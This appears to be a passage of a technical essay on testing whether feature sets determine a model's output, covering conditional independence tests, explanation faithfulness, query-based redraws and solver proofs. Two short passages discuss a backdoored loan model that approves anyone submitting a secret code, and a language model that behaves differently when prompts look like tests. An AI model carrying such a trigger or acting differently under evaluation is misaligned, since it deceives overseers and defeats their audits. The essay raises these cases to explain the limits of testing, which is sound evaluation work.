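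Engineers can calculate a limit on how fast a neural network's output changes from its weights, but the limit may be too loose to use. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) enforced such a limit while training transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary baseline model's 39.4% required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴. At that limit, two inputs would have to be closer than 10⁻²⁶⁴ before a difference of 1 in their scores could refute anything. The trained model's output probably changes far more slowly than this upper bound allows, but the test requires a guaranteed limit.

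Text inputs can also be close by most measures of spelling but call for very different responses from a good assistant, as with "Delete the files" and "Do not delete the files." A distance measure that put these two far apart would have to reflect what the model does with them, which is what the analyst is trying to find out.

If the analyst knows a limit L on how fast the score can change, they could in principle cover the whole input space. Rao divides a cube of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of 1/m and uses the score at the centre of each. With d features, every score in a small cube is within L√d/(2m) of the score at its centre. For L = 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, this requires 50 small cubes for one feature, about 660,000 for three and 3.5 trillion for six.

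### What a statistical test can do without repeats

A statistical test might be able to use the whole sample without needing repeated values. It would test whether the output is conditionally independent of the remaining features given those in S, meaning that once the values of the features in S are known, the others give no further information about the output. For a deterministic model, this is equivalent to S being a determining set, except on inputs with probability zero. All the features together determine the output, so the remaining ones can add no information only if those in S already determine it.

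Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no such test works without further assumptions if the features in S are continuous. If a test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim, whatever the distribution of the data, then it also has at most a 5% chance of rejecting any false claim, however large the sample. The test is therefore no better at detecting false claims than rejecting 5% of claims at random.

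The proof hides information in digits that nobody looks at. Suppose the claim that income alone determines the bank's decision is false. We can make it true by setting the twelfth decimal place of everyone's income to 1 for applicants with a past default and 0 for the others, because the exact income then reveals the default record. But the data have hardly changed, so a test that usually rejected the claim before the change would usually still reject it, now wrongly. The full proof takes more care, because a test could in theory inspect the twelfth decimal place.

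The theorem assumes that all the variables have a joint probability density, and a continuous score that a model computes exactly from its inputs breaks this assumption. But Shah and Peters note that the output and the remaining features can be discrete as long as the features in S are continuous. For example, the output can be a yes-or-no loan decision and the remaining feature a default record, if the feature in S is an exact income.

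Knowing that the model is deterministic does not help, whether its output is a decision or a score. Suppose the range of incomes is divided into N tiny intervals, and everybody in the same interval has the same default record, picked at random for each interval in the usual proportions. Income then determines the default record and hence the output, so the claim is true in this imaginary population. If N is large enough, a sample of n applicants will almost never include two from the same interval, and without such a pair it looks exactly like a sample from the real population. A test that rarely rejects the true claim in these imaginary populations will therefore rarely reject the false claim in the real one.

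This argument fails if the analyst knows how default records relate to income. Suppose researchers generated 1,000 test applicants and flipped a coin to decide whether each had a past default. If income alone determined the decision, the model would refuse applicants with and without a default about equally often. But if half of the applicants earn less than £40,000, the bank's model refuses about 250 of the roughly 500 applicants with a default and none of the others. This refutes the claim that income alone determines the decision beyond reasonable doubt, even if no two applicants have the same income.

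An analyst who does not know the relationship may be willing to assume that it changes little between neighbouring incomes. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, analyse tests that group similar inputs into bins, which can be as small as two, and shuffle one variable within each bin. The analyst sorts the 1,000 applicants by income and pairs each with a neighbour. In about 125 of the 500 pairs, the two applicants have different default records and different decisions, and the bank always refused the one with the default. If income alone mattered, it would have done so in only about half of these pairs. Pairs that straddle an income cutoff don't bias this comparison, because the applicant below the cutoff is about as likely as the other to have the default.

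Smaller bins make the assumption safer but leave fewer rows to shuffle in each. An earlier version of the method used about n^(2/5) bins for n rows, or 16 for 1,000 applicants. Chen and colleagues prove that bins of two rows lose at most a constant factor in power if the distributions change smoothly. With many features, though, even an input's nearest neighbour may be far away.

Most tests in use meet a weaker standard than Shah and Peters require. The rate at which they reject any fixed true claim falls to 5% or below as the sample grows, but nobody knows how large a sample this takes. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that no such test can eventually catch every false claim. Two earlier published arguments to the contrary contained errors. For any such test, there are false claims that it rejects barely more than 5% of the time, even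 with unlimited data. The weaker standard still has some value, because Sutherland also constructs a test that eventually rejects every false claim more than 5% of the time and nearly always rejects those with a strong enough dependence.

He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, suggest that popular tests often fail because of errors in estimating averages, and doubt that hidden digits are the cause. The test Shah and Peters propose, for example, predicts the output and another feature from the features in S, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. If both predictions miss the same bend in the data, the errors will be correlated even when the claim is true.

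Chatterjee's correlation coefficient equals 1 exactly when the output is a function of the chosen features and 0 exactly when the two are independent. *On continuity of Chatterjee's rank correlation and related dependence measures* (2025) gives the version for several features. However, any joint distribution of continuous variables is arbitrarily close to one in which the output is an exact function of the features. For example, if we divide the ranges of incomes and scores into 10,000 strips each and match the strips in a suitably scrambled order, every income has exactly one score, yet the two look unrelated on a 100 by 100 grid. Bücher and Dette (2024) show in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* that if a reasonably regular 95% confidence interval is valid for every continuous distribution, then with a probability of at least 90% it contains every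 value from the true coefficient up to 1. Such an interval can therefore rule out that income determines the score at most 10% of the time. Intervals that are valid for each distribution only in the long run, as the sample grows, may do better.

### Measuring how often explanations hold

The same shortage of repeats affects anyone who checks a tool that explains single decisions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure the quality of such a tool by two probabilities:

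- Consistency is the probability that an input has the same output as another random input with the same explanation.
- Sufficiency is the probability that an input has the same output as another random input to which its explanation applies, even if the tool explained that other input differently.

They illustrate this with a model that classifies photos by landscape. Suppose the tool explains one "savannah" label by the presence of a zebra. Consistency concerns the other photos that the tool explains by a zebra, while sufficiency concerns every photo with a zebra in it, including one that the tool explains by a baobab tree.

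For explanations that list feature values, a sufficiency of 1 means that each list is locally sufficient, apart from inputs with probability zero. For anchors, sufficiency is the average precision. SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. Its sufficiency is hard to define because it is unclear which other inputs a list of SHAP scores applies to.

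To estimate either probability, Dasgupta and colleagues take each sampled input in turn, find the other sampled inputs that match its explanation, and calculate how many of them have the same output. The estimate is the average

M̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − 1)/(Nᵢ − 1),

where Nᵢ is the number of sampled inputs that match the explanation of input i, including i itself, and Aᵢ is the number of those with the same output as i. If an input has no match except itself, its term counts as 0. They prove that the mean squared error is at most

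4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²,

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share that match it. The second term comes from inputs without a match, and it stays large if the tool has many different explanations to give.

They tried the estimator on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using five samples of 1,000 reviews and four ways of highlighting words:

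| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The true values in the last row are both 1 because the model always gives the same output for the same words. The estimates are 0 because no two reviews in the samples match. Dasgupta and colleagues regard such low scores as conservative, but readers cannot tell from a 0 whether the explanations are wrong or untested. It would be clearer to report both the share of inputs that have a match and the share of matches that agree.

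No estimator could solve the underlying problem, as they show with two imaginary tools. Take an infinite set of inputs, half with one output and half with the other. The first tool gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second sorts the inputs into pairs with opposite outputs and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely contain no complete pair, so under either tool the analyst sees no explanation more than once.

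Fewer possible explanations make the task easier. Dasgupta and colleagues trained decision trees on census data and explained each output by the path through the tree, which makes both true values 1. With 64 leaves, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate took 4,300 examples to reach 0.9. This is roughly as expected, because if all 2,048 leaves were equally common, about 12% of the 4,300 examples would be alone in their leaf and count as 0.

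Another remedy is to make the explanations coarser. SHAP scores are long decimals that almost never repeat, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried cutting them to one or two decimal places, and keeping only their signs, their ranking or the signs of the five largest. They estimated SHAP's consistency on six datasets:

| Form of the scores | Heart disease | Chess | Avila | Bank marketing | Adult (census) | Forest cover |
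|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two decimals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| One decimal | 0.48 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Signs | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Ranking | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Signs of top five | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

The original scores have a true consistency of 1, so the low estimates in the first row are almost entirely estimation error. On the census data, the estimate rose from 0.02 to 0.95 because rounding made matches easier to find, not because it made SHAP more faithful. Rounding can lower the true consistency but not raise it, since it can give the same explanation to inputs with different outputs. Dasgupta and colleagues advise people to try several methods and keep the best for their data. That is reasonable for choosing a format,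 but someone who reports only the highest of six scores has picked it because it was high, and should check it on new examples.

More exact explanations also match fewer inputs. For one person in the census data, an anchor with a required precision of 0.5 applied to 7,438 people in the test set, and 95% of them had the same output. With a required precision of 0.95, the anchor applied to 1,690 people, and 98% had the same output.

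Both measures also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two groups, putting three quarters of the people with one label in the first and three quarters of those with the other label in the second. Anchors had the highest estimated consistency in one group, at 0.934, and rounded SHAP scores had the highest in the other, at 0.885. The loan example is more extreme: as an explanation of the refusal, U = 1 has a sufficiency of only 1/4 among all eight possible applicants, but a sufficiency of 1 in the bank whose urban branches handle exactly the applicants it refuses.

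### Auditing explanations in high dimensions

Dasgupta and colleagues need explanations that match exactly, at least after rounding. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) instead treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around one input. An anchor predicts a single output throughout a box, while LIME and gradient methods implicitly fit a linear rule around the input. SHAP does not fit this description because it does not specify a region.

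A hypothetical company uses a model to make hiring decisions and explains each decision, but it might be making the explanations up. An auditor collects n random applications with their decisions and explanations, but cannot query the model. Each explanation gives a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within a region of inputs. The explanation's local loss is the probability that the model disagrees with the rule on a random input from that region. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some threshold γ.

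The number of examples this takes depends on λ, the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region. If λ is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 will rarely contain another input from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that unless the number of examples is nearly proportional to 1/λ, any auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. They also describe an auditor that, ignoring logarithmic factors, needs only a number proportional to 1/λ to reach a fixed accuracy.

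This is far more than the square root in the birthday argument, because the auditor needs many examples in the same region to estimate the loss accurately, and that takes more data than finding one agreeing pair. With 1/λ regions of equal size, it takes roughly (1/λ)^(1−1/m) examples before some region contains m of them. The exponent is 1/2 for m = 2 and approaches 1 as m grows.

In high dimensions, λ can be tiny even for a simple model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg take inputs on three concentric spheres of almost equal size, where the model gives one output on the middle sphere and the other output on the remaining two. They explain the output at a point on the outermost sphere with a linear rule that applies within a ball around the point. If the ball is large, the curvature of the spheres makes any linear rule inaccurate. They prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth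 of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion.

They believe the regions are also extremely small for common explanations of images, but they base this on published examples and did not measure it. Anchors for tables with few columns are easier to audit because the method looks for large regions.

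The lower bound applies to estimating how often explanations fail. Refuting a single explanation can be much easier. If the company claims that everyone with certain qualifications gets an interview, one rejected applicant with those qualifications disproves the claim. But the sample has to include such an applicant, and it will usually include nobody from a region that contains a billionth of all inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who can only pool the decisions and explanations they have received will often be unable to check the explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

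## Querying the model on new inputs

An analyst who can run the model can make up an applicant with exactly the right income and see what the model outputs, rather than wait for a real one.

The comparison between models and databases fails mainly because researchers can query a model on new inputs. Beretta and colleagues study random examples because medical researchers can't "just make up a patient" and see whether that patient has a disease. The researchers could make up a patient for a model that predicts the disease, but they would learn about the model rather than the disease.

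### Fixing some features and redrawing the rest

To test whether a set S of features determines the output, the analyst can do the following:

1. Pick an input at random and record the model's output.
2. Keep its values on the features in S and draw new values for all the other features.
3. Run the model on the new input and compare the two outputs.
4. Start again with a fresh input.

The analyst now builds every pair to agree on the features being tested. To test whether U determines the bank's decision, the analyst can start from the third applicant, who has D = 0, I = 0 and U = 0, and redraw D and I uniformly while keeping U = 0. This gives four equally likely applicants, and the model refuses one of them, although it accepted the original. If the starting applicant is random too, the two decisions differ with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the chance that the decisions match in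 all of ten such pairs is below 1%. When the analyst tests {D, I} instead, only U changes, and the decisions never differ.

The analyst should redraw all the other features together. For an applicant with D = 0 and I = 1, changing either D or I alone leaves the decision at "accepted", but changing both produces a refusal. An analyst who varied one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters for this applicant.

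The analyst can test whether exact income determines the model's decision by entering £18,250 twice, once with a past default and once without. The model refuses one application and accepts the other, so income alone does not determine the decision. Someone can likewise test whether a user's latest message determines whether a chatbot refuses by pasting the same message after two different conversations.

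Querying also works for large feature sets. For the model whose outputs are coin flips, a false set of 20 features had a 79% chance of explaining every output in a random sample of 1,000 inputs. If the analyst holds those 20 features fixed and redraws the other 80, the output changes about half the time, so ten such pairs of inputs have a more than 99.9% chance of showing that the set is false.

### What a run without differences proves

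Finding no difference in N pairs only puts an upper limit on how often the claim fails. If the outputs of a random pair differ with probability q, then N independent pairs all agree with probability (1 − q)^N, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/N. The analyst can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/N. With 3,000 pairs, this limit is about 0.1%.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule back to 1975 in the medical literature and warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial. The rule also works for subgroups if N is the size of the subgroup, so an analyst who wants a limit for urban applicants counts only the pairs with U = 1.

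With held-out examples, the analyst first needed a rule that predicts the output from S, and the right rule could be hard to find. The test with redrawn pairs needs no such rule, but it bounds the error rate of the best one. Let p be the fraction of inputs that the model refuses in a group with the same values on S. Two random inputs from this group get different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). The best guess for the group is its more common decision, which is wrong for a fraction p or 1 − p of the inputs, whichever is smaller. That fraction always lies between p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all groups, the error rate of the best rule that uses only S is therefore between q/2 and q. For U, q is 3/8, and the best rule is to accept everyone, which is wrong for a quarter of applicants.

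The 3/N limit requires a fresh starting input for each pair. If the analyst takes one applicant with D = 0 and redraws the other features 300 times, the model accepts all 300. These results are good evidence about applicants with D = 0, but no evidence about applicants with D = 1.

### The total Sobol index

Engineers ask the same question about computer simulations when they want to know which inputs they can safely ignore. Their usual measure is the total Sobol index. For the features outside S, it is

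T = E[ Var( f(X) | X_S ) ] / Var( f(X) ),

the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the features in S are known. As Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, explains, the index is zero exactly when the output is a function of the features in S with probability one. Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, prove that it also equals the share of the variance that the best possible predictor based on S fails to explain.

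To estimate the numerator, the analyst draws two versions of the remaining features for the same values of S and averages ½(y − y′)² over many pairs, where y and y′ are the model's outputs for the two versions. For a decision coded as 0 or 1, this average estimates q/2.

Dividing by the total variance corrects for failure rates that are low only because refusals are rare. Suppose only 1% of applicants have a past default and half have a low income, independently of each other and of the branch. Two applicants matched only on branch get different decisions about 1% of the time, but D and I together still have a total Sobol index of 1, because the branch explains none of the variance in decisions. An analyst who reports q should also report the index.

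### How anchors use queries

The anchors method applies this kind of test to single decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require a rule to have a precision of at least 0.95 on randomly altered inputs that satisfy it. Their method needs a model it can run and a way to generate altered inputs, rather than a dataset of recorded outputs.

The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the refused loan applicant, with uniform redraws, the empty rule has a precision of 1/4. Adding U = 1 leaves the precision at 1/4, even though U = 1 looked like a perfect explanation of this refusal on the analyst's four recorded rows. Adding D = 1 or I = 0 raises it to 1/2. The method picks one of these two and adds the other in the next round, which raises the precision to 1.

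The method repeatedly compares the candidate rule that has the best estimate so far with the rival that could still turn out to be better, and it stops when the gap between them is clear enough. Running the model equally often for every candidate would waste most of the runs. The result holds with high probability.

Ribeiro and colleagues redraw values differently for each kind of data. In a table, they keep the values in the rule and take the rest of the row from another real row. In text, they replace the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. In an image, they keep some regions and put a different image behind them. One of their image models still labelled the image "beagle" when the dog was underwater or had a human body. In another test, a system that answers questions about images answered "dog" to almost any question beginning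 with "What", including one about a toenail in a flowchart.

Such findings depend on the redraws, and software does not always follow the published method. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the official code for text alters words differently from the way the original paper describes, and that the code looks for the shortest rule instead of the one that covers the most inputs.

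Other researchers have tested whether anchors are sufficient. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) tests anchors for boosted trees against the standard that no change to the other features may alter the output, and concludes that such explanations are unlikely to justify people's trust in AI. That standard is harsh for a method that asks for only 95% precision, although Ribeiro and colleagues invite it by writing that changes to the other features "do not matter". *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) found that anchors for decision trees were neither short nor precise, which is more damaging because it uses the method's own measure. The result held whether the redrawn values came from the training data or from a uniform distribution.

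### Finding the features with fewer queries

Queries can also help the analyst find a determining set. The analyst starts with two inputs that have different outputs and builds a third that copies half of their differing features from one and half from the other. Its output must differ from at least one of the original two outputs. The analyst keeps the new input and an original whose output differs from it, which now differ in only about half as many features, and repeats the process. With 100 features, about seven queries lead to two inputs that differ in a single feature and have different outputs, so every determining set must contain that feature.

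The analyst then holds that feature fixed, redraws the rest, and searches again whenever the two inputs in a pair get different outputs. In the loan sample, the refused applicant (1, 0, 1) and the accepted applicant (0, 0, 0) differ in D and U. The model also refuses the intermediate applicant (1, 0, 0), who differs from the accepted one only in D, so D matters. Holding D fixed and redrawing I and U soon gives another pair with different outputs, and searching between them identifies I. With D and I both fixed, no further pair gets different outputs.

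*Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (2026) lists the main results on how many queries it takes to test whether a model depends on at most k features. If all inputs are equally likely, about k log k + k/ε queries are enough to distinguish such a model from one that differs from every such model on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Every method needs at least about k log k queries. The number of queries doesn't depend on the total number of features, because the tester can sort the features into random groups and search for the groups that affect the output. Identifying the individual features that affect the output takes a few more queries for each.

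The table compares this with the number of random examples given by Beretta and colleagues' formula, for 100 features and ε = 0.01. It ignores constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms for the queries.

| k | Random examples | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,700 | 1,030 |
| 20 | 710,000 | 2,090 |
| 40 | 840 million | 4,210 |

The number of queries rises only a little faster than k.

Most of this advantage can depend on choosing each query based on earlier answers. If the tester must write all the inputs in advance, about k^1.5 queries are still enough when all inputs are equally likely, but a guarantee that holds for whatever population the inputs come from requires at least 2^(k/3) queries, ignoring constant factors. For k = 60, that is about a million. Many evaluations of AI models use a fixed list of prompts, so testers can't follow up on a surprising answer with a better question.

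### Where the redrawn values come from

An instruction to redraw the other features must specify how often each value should appear. With uniform redraws, the false claim about U fails for 3/8 of pairs, so seven pairs are enough to expose it with 95% confidence. In the population where 1% of applicants have a past default, redrawing D and I at their real frequencies makes about 1% of pairs differ, so the analyst needs about 300 pairs for the same confidence. Uniform redraws are therefore better for finding this failure, but the analyst needs the real frequencies to estimate how often it would affect the bank's applicants.

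The choice can also determine whether the claim fails. In the bank whose urban branches handle exactly the applicants with D = 1 and I = 0, 3/8 of pairs again differ if the analyst draws D and I independently of the branch. If the analyst draws them conditionally, from the applicants who use that branch, no pair differs and U passes.

Mazo gives the extreme example of sin(x₁) + x₂x₃, where x₁ is always −π, 0 or π, and one of x₂ and x₃ is always 1 and the other −1. The sine is then always 0 and the product always −1. Under this distribution the empty set determines the output, even though the formula contains three features.

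Even a slight change in the assumed distribution can shift the measures. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) studies this effect for total Sobol indices. In some cases the indices are unstable, but their ranking of the features may be more stable.

Conditional redraws stay within the inputs that occur, but they bring back the problem of values that never repeat. To redraw the default record conditionally on an income of exactly £18,250, the analyst has to know what other applicants with that income are like, and the records contain only one. Huang and Joseph note that the standard methods require a formula for the conditional distribution, which people rarely have for real data. They also cite a complaint that made-up inputs can be "unlikely, physically impossible, or even logically impossible". Their own method avoids both problems by using only recorded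 data and comparing each input with its nearest neighbours. This is sensible when nobody can query the system, but it has the weaknesses of any test based on near pairs.

A practical compromise is to run the test with independent redraws and then inspect the pairs whose outputs differ. If both applicants in one of these pairs could exist, the claim is false for real applicants. If every pair includes an impossible applicant, such as a four-year-old with thirty years of employment, the claim may still hold for the people the bank serves. Somebody has to judge which made-up inputs are possible, and database designers have developed a way to get these judgments.

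### Tables made for an expert to criticise

A designer cannot query a table, but can query a person who knows the subject. Suppose the head of the university department has told the designer only that each course has one textbook, so the declared rule is Course → Textbook. The designer then makes up this table:

| Teacher | Course | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Data Structures | Book A |
| Okafor | Algorithms | Book A |
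| Lind | Data Structures | Book A |
| Okafor | Databases | Book B |

The table obeys the declared rule and violates every functional dependency that doesn't follow from it. For instance, the first two rows violate Textbook → Course, and the first and third violate Course → Teacher. Such a table is called an Armstrong relation. *On the Interaction of Functional and Inclusion Dependencies with Independence Atoms* (2021) describes these tables as perfect samples, because they satisfy a dependency exactly when it follows from the declared rules. An ordinary table of records may also satisfy other dependencies by accident.

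The designer asks the head of department whether all these rows could occur together. If the head says that two people never teach the same course, the designer has found a missing rule, Course → Teacher. *Armstrong Relations for Ontology Design and Evaluation*, by Harmse, Britz and Gerber, gives an example in which an expert looks at a made-up timetable and notices a lecturer giving two courses at the same time in the same room. The designers then add a rule against it.

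Le, Link and Ferrarotti (2013), in *Effective Recognition and Visualization of Semantic Requirements by Perfect SQL Samples*, tested how well this works with 50 teams of database students. Each team read a description of a company's records of employees, projects, dates, roles and hours, and listed the rules it thought should hold. Software then produced an Armstrong table for those rules, and the team revised its list until it was satisfied. The tables helped teams recognise nearly all the true rules they had missed, but didn't help them notice false rules they had already declared.

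The teaching table shows why. If the designer had wrongly declared Textbook → Course, the table would not have contained two courses with Book A, and the head of department would have seen nothing impossible in it to object to. To catch a false rule, someone has to show the expert a row that breaks it and ask whether that row could occur.

The same applies to anyone writing test inputs for a model. An analyst who believes that urban applicants are the ones with past defaults and low incomes may make up only urban applicants who fit that description, and the model will refuse them all. Useful inputs are those for which the claim and its rivals predict different outputs, such as an urban applicant with a high income. The analyst can get the output by running the model instead of relying on an expert's memory, but may still need an expert to judge whether the input is realistic.

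### Conditions that nobody thought to vary

Redrawing "all the other features" covers only the features on the analyst's list. In *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with models that make predictions from whole databases of linked tables. Their explanations are database views, which are queries that select part of the data, such as certain columns. They start from Nash, Segoufin and Vianu's definition of determinacy, in which views determine a result if any two databases that agree on the views give the same result. This is the definition of a determining set, applied to whole databases instead of inputs.

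Exact determinacy is too strict a requirement for a large neural network, so Rissaki and colleagues measure how much predictions change on average when they keep the view fixed and scramble the rest of the database. For a view made of columns, they shuffle the values in all the other columns among the rows.

In one experiment, Rissaki and colleagues took a database of clinical trials with 15 tables and almost six million rows, and made up an outcome that depended only on whether a study had more than one sponsor. A model learned this pattern well, but explanations based on columns did not identify any column about sponsors. Shuffling the sponsors' details did not change how many sponsors each study had, so these tests held constant the fact that determined the outcome, though nobody had listed it as a feature. The effect of having more than one sponsor appeared when they used explanations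 based on the links between tables and scrambled those links instead.

In another experiment, the researchers planted a column of reviewers' ratings that revealed the outcome. The explanation immediately singled out that column. When only three of ten categories of rating revealed the outcome, explanations based on columns pointed to the rating and its category, and explanations based on rows then identified the three categories. These are good tests because the researchers already knew the right answer.

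On real tasks the explanations are approximate. For those based on links, predictions still moved by about 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rissaki and colleagues also compared shuffling each column separately with shuffling all the excluded columns together. They got similar results and call their measure robust. But both kinds of shuffling break the connection between the kept columns and the shuffled ones, which is what mattered for the specialised bank branches. The similar results therefore don't show that conditional redraws would give the same answer.

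They also retrained models on only the selected data. In one task, the selection left out 95% of the database and the retrained model predicted slightly better. In another, the accuracy score fell from 76.5 to 67.3. Good predictions after retraining show that the selected data are enough for some model to predict well, but not that the original model relied on them, because retraining produces a different model.

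With language models, unlisted conditions are harder to spot. Suppose every prompt in a safety evaluation is neatly formatted, ends with a clear question and reads like an exam. Even if the evaluators vary the topic, names and language, all the prompts will still look like tests. If the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the evaluation cannot reveal it. To find out, the evaluators have to write the same request in the style of an ordinary user and compare the replies. They need several versions in each style, because rewriting a prompt also changes its length and wording.

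The same problem arises when explaining a model's internal parts. Suppose the twenty texts that most strongly activate one neuron in a language model are all French recipes. "French", "food" and "French recipes" each explain all twenty. Running the model on a French contract and an English recipe would separate the three explanations, and a researcher can write both texts in a few minutes. Reading the next twenty most activating texts might only turn up more French recipes.

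### Exceptions too rare for random queries

Random queries are unlikely to find very rare exceptions. Suppose a feature set is correct except at one of the 2³⁰ possible settings of the other features, where the output changes. A million uniformly random queries have about a one in a thousand chance of finding that setting, and an even chance requires about 740 million.

After a million random queries without a difference, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. The actual rate is about one in a billion, so the bound is correct, but the feature set is still not sufficient. Whether that matters depends on why the exception is there. If it is an accident that no real input will ever trigger, most people can ignore it. If somebody trained the model to approve any loan application that contains a secret 30-bit code, that person knows which input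 to submit, so the low failure rate on random queries offers no protection.

With 30 other binary features, the analyst could try every combination of their values in about 12 days at a thousand queries a second. With 100, it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

A random test can be reliable if the analyst knows something about the model's structure. Suppose the model is a decision tree that checks at most K binary features per decision, and the analyst is testing an explanation of one of its decisions. Any exception to the explanation lies in a branch that depends on at most K features, so a uniform redraw reaches it with a probability of at least 1/2ᴷ. After 3 × 2ᴷ redraws without a difference, the analyst can be 95% confident that there is no exception. For K = 10, that is about 3,100 redraws. This is consistent with a proof by Günther and colleagues that anchors of any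 precision are informative about trees with a known depth limit.

Without such a limit, random queries cannot rule out an exception unless they cover every input. To rule out every exception in a large network, an analyst needs a method that works from the network's weights, as solvers do, instead of sampling its outputs.

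## Proving the claim over the whole input space

If the bank gives the analyst the model's formula as well as a way to run it, the analyst can try to prove that there are no exceptions instead of looking for them one input at a time. Such a proof must account even for exceptions too rare for random queries to find, such as a secret 30-bit code that gets any loan approved, because the formula contains that rule.

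### Using a solver to look for a counterexample

A solver is a program that takes a list of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist. To check whether D = 1 and I = 0 are enough to explain a refusal, the analyst enters three conditions:

- D = 1 and I = 0.
- The output follows the bank's formula, which refuses exactly the applicants with D = 1 and I = 0.
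- The output is "accepted".

No applicant can meet all three, so the solver reports that there is no solution. This proves that D = 1 and I = 0 are locally sufficient. If the analyst replaces the first condition with U = 1, the solver finds a solution, such as the applicant 0, 0, 1, and the new explanation of the refusal fails.

With three features, the solver could try all eight inputs, but with 100 it has to rule out many inputs at once. For example, once it has deduced that the model never refuses anyone with D = 0, it can skip all 2⁹⁹ inputs with that value when it looks for a refusal.

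Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, proposed using solvers in this way for any model that someone can write as a set of constraints. The same three researchers applied the idea to boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many small decision trees. Their illustration classifies the zoo animals with one tree per class, and each tree asks one question:

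| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Has a tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Has feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Has six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Has fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Has a backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Gives milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Is venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Every score in the table becomes a condition for the solver, such as "if the animal gives milk, the mammal score is 0.3615".

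According to the anchors method, this model classifies a pit viper as a reptile because it lacks hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and is not venomous. A solver can find such a counterexample with a single check.

### Removing features one at a time

To find an explanation rather than check one, the analyst can start with all the values of the input and try to remove each in turn, as Amgoud and colleagues do on a sample. The difference is that a solver now checks each removal against all possible inputs instead of the recorded rows. For the accepted applicant 0, 0, 0, this deletion algorithm goes as follows:

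| Value to remove | Values still fixed | Refused applicant with those values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | D = 0, I = 0 | none | remove it |
| I = 0 | D = 0 | none | remove it |
| D = 0 | none | 1, 0, 0 | keep it |

The result is D = 0, which is the model's real reason for accepting this applicant.

The algorithm needs to check each feature only once. If removing a feature's value allows a counterexample, that counterexample still matches the remaining values after the algorithm removes others.

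As with a sample, the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the values. For the pit viper, Ignatiev and colleagues obtained an explanation with six values: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The table of scores shows that "venomous" could replace "a tail". The reptile score would then be 0.0290, which is higher than the amphibian score even for an animal without a tail.

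Even if no value can be removed from an explanation, a shorter explanation may exist, and finding the shortest is believed to be a harder problem. On a German credit dataset, the deletion algorithm's explanations averaged 9.0 features and took about 8 seconds each when it started from a failed anchor. The shortest explanations averaged 6.3 features and took about 63 seconds each.

### Two copies of the model

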